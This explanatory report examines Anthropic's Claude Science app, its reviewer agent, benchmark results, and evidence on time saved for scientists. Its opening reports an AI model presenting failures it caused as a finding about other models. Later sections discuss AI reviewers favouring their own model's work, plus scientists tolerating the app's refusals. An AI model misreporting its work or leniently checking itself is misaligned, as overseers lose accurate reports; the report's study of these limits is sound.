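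Mistakes of the last kind are easy to make. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI had asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra limited those models to too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A log would have shown the limit, and the 22% figure may well have been correct, but the conclusion about the models' abilities was wrong.

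### What the reviewer agent sees

The provenance record makes most results easy to trace, but it has gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude's temporary files disappear a few hours after a session ends unless the user asks to keep them. A colleague who wants to see an unsaved intermediate table would have to run the code again. The record also can't cover work done before the data reached the app, so if someone had already deleted 12 odd-looking samples from the spreadsheet, it wouldn't show why.

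According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer agent reads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved artifacts and the record of what ran. It runs after responses and periodically during long tasks, and users can request a review at any time. Its findings appear on a card with the claim, the evidence against it and a link to the relevant part of the transcript.

The reviewer agent reads the plan, so it can detect a missing step. For example, if the plan said to remove duplicate samples and the code never did, the chart might still look normal, and someone who saw only the chart would be unlikely to find the problem.

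Some calculation errors are harder for the reviewer agent to catch. In the earlier example of a genetic risk score, the code counted the wrong version of a variant and got 0.10 instead of 0.30. The saved file and Claude's summary would both contain 0.10, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The agent might still spot the mistake in the code, but it would need information on which version the published effect size referred to.

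It can also flag a conclusion that goes beyond what the method can show, such as a claim that a gene causes a disease when the analysis found only a correlation. But it doesn't judge whether the method suited the research question. Anthropic stated this limit in its launch-day documentation too, so it probably applied during at least the last part of early access.

Labs can add their own checks to every review, and these can't weaken the built-in ones. A genetics lab could tell the reviewer agent to confirm which version of each variant the code counts. Labs can also create a specialist agent to judge the choice of method. Both options work best for mistakes the lab already knows to look for.

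### What users asked for and noticed

Testers requested a "replication" button, which is the best evidence that early users wanted more checking. Francis told Mackenzie that the button noticeably improved accuracy.

That is encouraging, but there are no accuracy figures from before or after the change. Anthropic's models were also improving during those months, which could explain some of the difference. It also isn't clear what the button did, because replication in science usually means repeating a study, while Mackenzie describes a review of existing output. The button may have become the app's "Request review" command, which does not repeat the analysis.

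Kelvin Lau, the EPFL researcher who may have started using the app only after the launch, found it more transparent than ordinary Claude. "It really shows you step-by-step," Lau said of how the app presents its code and the reasons for each action. Lau also thought it ran more of the analysis on the user's own device, which helps privacy but can slow computations.

This openness mainly helps people trace a result. A biologist who sees that Claude dropped all the samples from one hospital can ask why. The code is what ran, but the explanation is Claude's own account of its reasons and could be mistaken.

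### Turner's launch-day test

Stephen Turner's *Test Driving Claude Science* is the most detailed outside account of checking the app's work. Turner was not an early-access user, having first tried the app on June 30. Turner describes giving it two jobs.

The app suggested the first one, a literature search on AI and biosecurity, and wrote its own prompt for a "comprehensive meta-analysis". It searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers, and produced charts, spreadsheets of papers and a report on trends in the field. Turner noted that this was not really a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results of the studies statistically.

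Turner had put off the second job for more than a year. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List classifies species by extinction risk, and Turner had written in a draft paper that species can move to less threatened categories. A peer reviewer asked for evidence, but Turner had no time to do the analysis and cut the sentence.

Turner asked Claude Science to collect the Red List data and summarize the trends for each class of plants and animals, preferably in R. Claude worked unattended for two hours and spent most of that time waiting, partly because it had added pauses to avoid overloading the IUCN's database.

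Claude found that 31.8% of the species with enough data were threatened. Cycads, a group of palm-like plants, had the highest share of threatened species of any large class, at 69%. Claude also compared the earliest and latest assessments of 36,492 species and other groups. Among sharks and rays, 30.5% had moved to a higher-risk category and 8.1% to a lower one.

Some of Claude's judgment was good. It warned that the apparent recovery of amphibians and mammals was almost certainly not real. A species can change category because scientists have learned more about it or revised its classification, even if its numbers haven't changed. The same problem could affect sharks and rays, but Claude called their decline the "robust genuine signal". Turner published only part of the analysis, so it's unclear whether Claude had ruled out the problem there.

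After a quick look at the code, Turner described some of its choices as ones "I probably wouldn't have made". The post doesn't list them or call them errors, and another analyst might have made the same ones. But Turner had already approved the plan, so either the plan left these choices out or they were easy to miss in it.

Turner intends to verify everything carefully before writing a paper, so the two prompts and roughly $50 of extra usage produced a literature report and a first draft of an analysis. The $50 doesn't include Turner's time for checking, which could be worth more.

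### How often is it wrong?

Anthropic's documentation gives neither an error rate for Claude Science nor the share of errors its reviewer agent catches. This is surprising because, according to Anthropic's product guide, 79% of the scientists the company interviewed named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI.

The closest measurements come from tests of Claude models outside the app. These tests used newer models than the early users had and didn't include the app's reviewer agent.

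*BixBench3* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from published studies in computational biology. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, with a score of 0.406, largely because it did not follow the required output format on three tasks. In one, it replaced the specified column names with its own, so the grading software treated the columns as missing. With those three tasks left out for every model, Opus 5 scored 0.455 and came second to GPT 5.6 Sol, which scored 0.458.

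A person would probably recognize a renamed column immediately, so the lower score makes the science look worse than it was. But a lab that feeds Claude's output straight into another program could run into the same problem.

*NIBench* (2026) is more relevant to whether Claude draws the right conclusions. It gave agents claims about brain imaging to classify as supported, contradicted or left undetermined by the evidence. With access to the data, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% without it. Its wrong answers included 18 that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious.

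In the benchmark's examples, Opus 5.5 got reproducible numbers but misjudged what they meant, which suggests that the calculations were not the main problem. In all three runs, it wrongly classified one claim as supported, so a user who repeated the analysis would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Checking 800 citations

A hypothetical example shows why a reviewer agent can be useful even if it misses some errors. Suppose a long review article has 800 citations and 2% of them are wrong:

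- **Errors at the start:** 800 × 0.02 = 16
- **Errors left if the reviewer agent catches 80%:** 16 × 0.20 = 3.2, or about 3
- **Time to check every citation by hand at five minutes each:** 800 × 5 = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours

The 2%, the 80% and the five minutes are all assumptions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 language models in which the share of faulty references ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. Claude Science should do better than a model writing references from memory, because it can look papers up.

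The 80% is plausible, but it also depends on the model and the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. About 18 months before the September report, the systems caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026, the best ones caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in a test with single errors. Citations in a biology review may be easier or harder to check than these papers.

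A reviewer agent can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the 784 correct citations, it would add about 24 false flags to the 13 real ones. A person could check all 37 in about three hours, still far less than 67. In Claude Science, however, Claude reads and responds to the findings first. If Claude accepted a false alarm, it might replace a correct citation with a wrong one.

False alarms can be a serious problem. One project used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine astrophysics papers and reported 872 major errors. Durrett (2026) argues in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the papers. In one, Claude had objected to the statement that some simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that Claude's correction relied too heavily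 on a calibration the field generally avoids. Experts spotted these false alarms quickly, but so few cases can't establish how many of the 872 reported errors are false.

A lab could test the reviewer agent by checking a random sample of 100 of the 800 citations, which would take about eight hours. If all 16 errors were still there, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 3 were left, the chance would be 33%. Finding no errors would therefore be fairly good evidence that the reviewer agent had helped, but it wouldn't mean that the other 700 citations were all correct.

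### Claude checking Claude

The reviewer agent, like Lecoq's critic agents, might be too lenient toward work by another Claude model. Several 2026 studies found this kind of bias, which researchers call self-preference.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even though the authors' names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Hiding the author from a reviewer agent is therefore unlikely to remove this bias.

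*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favored their own output even when they graded it against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. On tests of medical answers and computer code, the bias grew as the outputs got longer, perhaps because long outputs are harder to evaluate. That would be a concern for a review of more than 100 pages.

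Using a more capable model may not reduce bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

A strong model that prefers its own answer to a much weaker model's may simply be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests confused this justified preference with bias, which is a good objection to some of this research. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* partly avoids the problem by comparing different judges' views of the same answer, so the bias is probably real, though its size depends on how researchers measure it.

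These studies also tested a different job from much of what the reviewer agent does. Ranking two medical answers is partly a matter of taste, but there is little room for favoritism in checking whether a number in Claude's summary matches the saved table, such as 5,000 against 500. The bias matters more when the reviewer agent judges whether a paper supports a sentence or whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. It could also affect Claude's choice between correcting its work and explaining why the reviewer's finding doesn't apply.

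Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favoritism. Suppose 8 of the 16 citation errors in the example came from difficult passages that Claude models tend to misread. The reviewer agent might catch only 2 of those 8, because it would misread the same passages, and 7 of the other 8. That would leave 7 errors instead of 3, mostly the ones that are hardest for a person to notice.

A lab could reduce this risk by having another company's model check the work too. The app lets users download the code behind an artifact as a script or notebook, which they could give to a different AI system or a colleague.

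### Checks by script and by people

An ordinary script handles some errors better than any language model. The scripts in Jack Gallant's review toolkit rebuild each reference from the article's permanent identifier, according to the Gallant Lab's *Literature reviews with no invented references*. This guards against both invented papers and real papers cited with the wrong authors or year. The script is unbiased and gives the same result every time.

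The Gallant Lab's scripts check references against the publishers' databases. A script that only checked whether Google Scholar listed a reference could approve a fake one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a steep rise since 2024 in references that appear in Google Scholar but match no real publication.

Journals evidently miss some fake references too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a Lancet study that found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

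Scripts can't judge whether a paper supports a claim, so someone still has to read the important papers. It makes sense to start with the ones that would change the conclusion if the review had misrepresented them.

People also still need to judge the choice of analysis. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The early users of Claude Science had older models than these.

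A bad method is easiest to fix when Claude proposes a plan, because changing a sentence then can save hours of computing. A biologist could ask which samples the analysis will leave out, how it will handle missing values, and what result would count against the hypothesis. Turner's experience suggests reading the code afterward as well. A researcher who can't read code could ask a colleague to do it, or have Claude list every assumption in the code and compare that list with the plan.

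## How much time did it save, and how strong is the evidence?

Claude Science probably saved its early users a lot of time on some tasks, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. According to the launch announcement, a review article used to take Lecoq's team "as many as two years", and Francis's lab now does its genetic analyses in about one-tenth of the time.

| | Lecoq's reviews | Francis's genetic analyses |
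|---|---|---|
| Time before | Up to two years each | No figure |
| Time with the app | No figure | About one-tenth of the time before |
| Who measured it? | Anthropic doesn't say | The figure comes from Francis, who may have estimated it |
| Does it include checking? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is the work as good? | Unknown, because no review is public | The lab validated the results but hasn't published the comparison |

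Lecoq had about 10 reviews after a few months of early access, but that isn't enough to calculate a reliable speed-up. If early access lasted four months, the rate was one review every 12 days, about 60 times as fast as one every two years. However, two years is the slowest case, and the new reviews may not be finished.

The two years is also elapsed time. A scientist who spends half a day a week on a review for two years puts in about 400 hours, or 10 weeks of full-time work. Agents don't have to fit a review around other duties and can work on several at once, so elapsed time could fall much more than the hours of human work.

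For Francis's lab, checking could change the figure most. Suppose an analysis took 100 hours by hand and takes 10 with the app. If someone spends 15 hours checking it, the total is 25 hours, and the analysis is four times as fast instead of ten times. Later checks might take less time if the lab saves a tested pipeline as a skill and reuses it.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI of 1,819 academic ChatGPT users, found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a check or a revision. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The count covers only the chats, so it leaves out any time they spent rereading papers or testing code themselves.

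### How much of the saving comes from the app?

Both figures compare Claude Science with the labs' earlier methods, which may not have involved AI. But labs could already use Claude models through Claude Code, and many computational biologists at the Allen Institute did.

Suppose an analysis takes 100 hours by hand, 20 with Claude Code and 10 with Claude Science. A lab that had been working by hand would need one-tenth of the time with Claude Science, but a lab that already used Claude Code would only halve its time by switching. No such three-way comparison appears to be public, so the real figures could be very different.

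Better models can also save time without any change to the app. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in which it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

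This was one programming task, and early users of Claude Science probably saw a smaller model improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Still, a tester who found that work went faster in June than in March could easily have credited the app for a speedup that came from a new model.

### What a tenfold gain does to a whole project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and analysis accounts for 30 of them. If the analysis becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 days, but the other 70 days don't change:

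- **New total:** 70 + 3 = 73 days
- **Overall speed-up:** 100 ÷ 73 = about 1.4 times

Even if the analysis took no time, the project would take 70 days. The time saved depends heavily on the share of the work that gets faster. In a lab that mostly analyzes existing genetic data, analysis might take 60 of the 100 days. The total would then fall to 40 + 6 = 46 days, making the project about 2.2 times as fast.

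The calculation assumes that the other steps stay the same, but faster analysis can make some of them longer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of software teams at 718 companies, found that AI coding tools raised productivity but that the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. When companies adopted AI agents, code review took longer and more of the code needed revision.

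Something similar may be happening in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI output, and said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make a person about 1.2 times as fast overall, though the gain on a few tasks could be much larger.

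METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, so even the company's own researchers don't seem to have sped up tenfold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

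### What 207,000 research sessions reveal

The 30% in the example is close to the average for scientists. Anthropic's November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions, *How scientists use Claude*, put data analysis at 27.6% of research time.

The sessions took place in August and September on individual subscription plans. Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains the method. A language model decided whether each session was scientific research, then labeled it with a field and one of 7,262 research tasks. The researchers kept only the labels, to protect users' privacy. They compared the share of sessions in each category with the share of time scientists spend on it:

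| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The early users of Claude Science fit this pattern, since Francis used it mainly for analysis and Lecoq for writing. But the 528 researchers in a survey that accompanied the study considered generating ideas and gathering data most important. When gathering data means recruiting patients or growing cells, Claude can't speed up that work.

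Researchers also spend 63.4% of their time on work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing, according to the study's estimates. Analysis therefore takes up about 10% of the average working week, so making it ten times faster would save about 3.6 hours of a 40-hour week.

Anthropic's economists also modeled how much more research AI could produce. With AI's current abilities, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI did every step that doesn't require physical work, output could rise 15- or 16-fold. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, the first fields Claude Science was built for.

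The study counts a session the same whether it saves five minutes or a week, so the percentages measure use, not time saved. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the labeling model chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%. Park adds that the main findings barely changed when the researchers kept only the labels the model was confident about. The researchers included Claude Science only as a side sample, to compare it with the general-purpose products.

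### Why users' estimates can mislead

A person who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without AI, and can badly misjudge the difference. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

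That trial tested AI tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than the ones the Claude Science testers had. METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time developers took by an estimated 18% for the returning group and 4% for the new one, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

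METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who benefited most were the least willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. That is the same tenfold saving that Francis estimated, so savings of that size may be ordinary on well-chosen tasks, and a trial like METR's could miss them.

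Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Users of Claude Science face the same problem. If a job runs unattended for two hours and the scientist spends ten minutes on it, either number could reasonably go into an estimate of time saved.

People's answers can also change when their expectations do. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least 10 hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved during that year, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. Perhaps developers had stopped comparing their work with a time before AI, or Atlassian reached a different mix of people.

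### The case for believing the scientists

Lecoq and Francis know their work far better than an outside evaluator would. Francis's lab had been doing genetic analyses of glioma for years, and Lecoq had recently gone through the slow process of writing a long review with dozens of colleagues. Both were comparing the app with a job they had done repeatedly, and exaggerating could have damaged their professional reputations.

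The savings Francis claimed are also far larger than the 19% effect that METR's developers misjudged. An effect of that size is easy to misjudge when tasks vary so much, but it's much harder to mistake a ten-week job for a one-week job. If Francis was wrong by a factor of two, the analysis would still take only a fifth of the old time.

All three scientists Mackenzie interviewed (Francis, Lecoq and Lau) said they would keep using Claude Science despite its mistakes and, in Francis's case, its refusals. People don't usually put up with such flaws in a tool that saves them nothing, although free or discounted access would make them more patient.

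Even if these users did save this much time, other users might not. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An expert can say precisely what to analyze and quickly notice when something looks wrong. A new graduate student who gave the app the same job might need several more attempts, and might accept a wrong answer that Francis would have rejected.

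Anthropic also chose which successes to publicize, so Francis's figure probably describes what a good case looks like.

### The closest thing to a controlled test

There appears to be no public controlled test of Claude Science. Anthropic ran one on Claude Code, which uses the same family of models, and published it on December 7 as *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

The participants were quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada who did not yet use coding agents regularly. Anthropic randomly gave 400 of them two months of a paid Claude plan and left 560 as a control group, then surveyed both groups over six months. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports the main results:

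- The scientists with free access started 14% more research projects.
- They submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, but the range ran from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so there may have been no difference.
- Claude Opus 5.5, which graded the papers, rated the two groups' work about equally.

Six months is short for academic publishing, and the extra projects could still become papers. Some people in the control group also started using AI during the trial, and 14% were paying for the same Claude plan after the free period, which would make any benefit look smaller. Claude Science might also help biologists more than Claude Code helped the social scientists, who rarely need genome databases or protein models.

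Anthropic also followed 248 researchers who had already adopted coding agents on their own. These researchers posted 27% more papers than the nonadopters, and their papers got higher grades. Coding agents looked much more powerful in this comparison than in the randomized one, but the early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic seems to have found many of its Claude Science testers among people who already used Claude, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

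After the free months ended, 31% of the scientists who had received access paid to keep it. They evidently found it useful, but they had not published measurably more, so a scientist's decision to keep using a tool is weak evidence of how much it increases the lab's output.

New evidence on Claude Science is most likely to come from the projects, up to 50 in all, that Anthropic agreed to fund after the launch. They were due to run until December 1, so it isn't surprising that no results appear to be public yet. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) mentioned support for hundreds of projects in several sciences, but that total covers far more than Claude Science.

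To measure how much time the app saves, Anthropic could compare the funded labs with applicants who narrowly missed out, counting the hours people spend on similar analyses, including checking. Fifty success stories without such a comparison would not settle the question. Giving some of the unfunded applicants credits for Claude Code would also help separate the app's contribution from that of the models.

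### What faster work may cost a lab

Francis, Lecoq and Lau worried about how science will adapt to AI that can write papers and analyze data much faster than people. One problem is that other scientists have to review the papers. If a lab submits 10 long review articles and each needs three peer reviewers for 10 hours, that makes 300 hours of work. When Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists before its trial, it also warned that coding agents could crowd the scholarly record and widen the gap between well-funded researchers and everyone else.

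Lau worried mainly about training. A lab head short of grant money might see AI as a quicker way to get work done than hiring a new scientist. Speaking to Mackenzie, Lau questioned whether the mission of an academic institute is "more productivity or to teach the next generation".

Labs may be tempted to give Claude Science the work they often give to students, because it is best at cleaning data, writing analysis scripts and summarizing papers. A student may take a month over an analysis that the app finishes in an afternoon. But the student learns during that month how the data can go wrong, and may be running a lab 15 years later.

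Students who do get hired could also learn less. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 52 software developers in which those with AI help scored lower on comprehension. The exception was people who used the AI to explain things instead of handing it the work. Claude Science encourages users to hand over the work, but students could also study its saved code and step-by-step explanations.

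This could eventually reduce the time savings, because they depend on people who can write a good request and recognize a bad result. A lab could protect that expertise by having each new student do one full analysis by hand before running it in the app. That would use up some of the time the app saves, but the student could then check Claude's result against their own.
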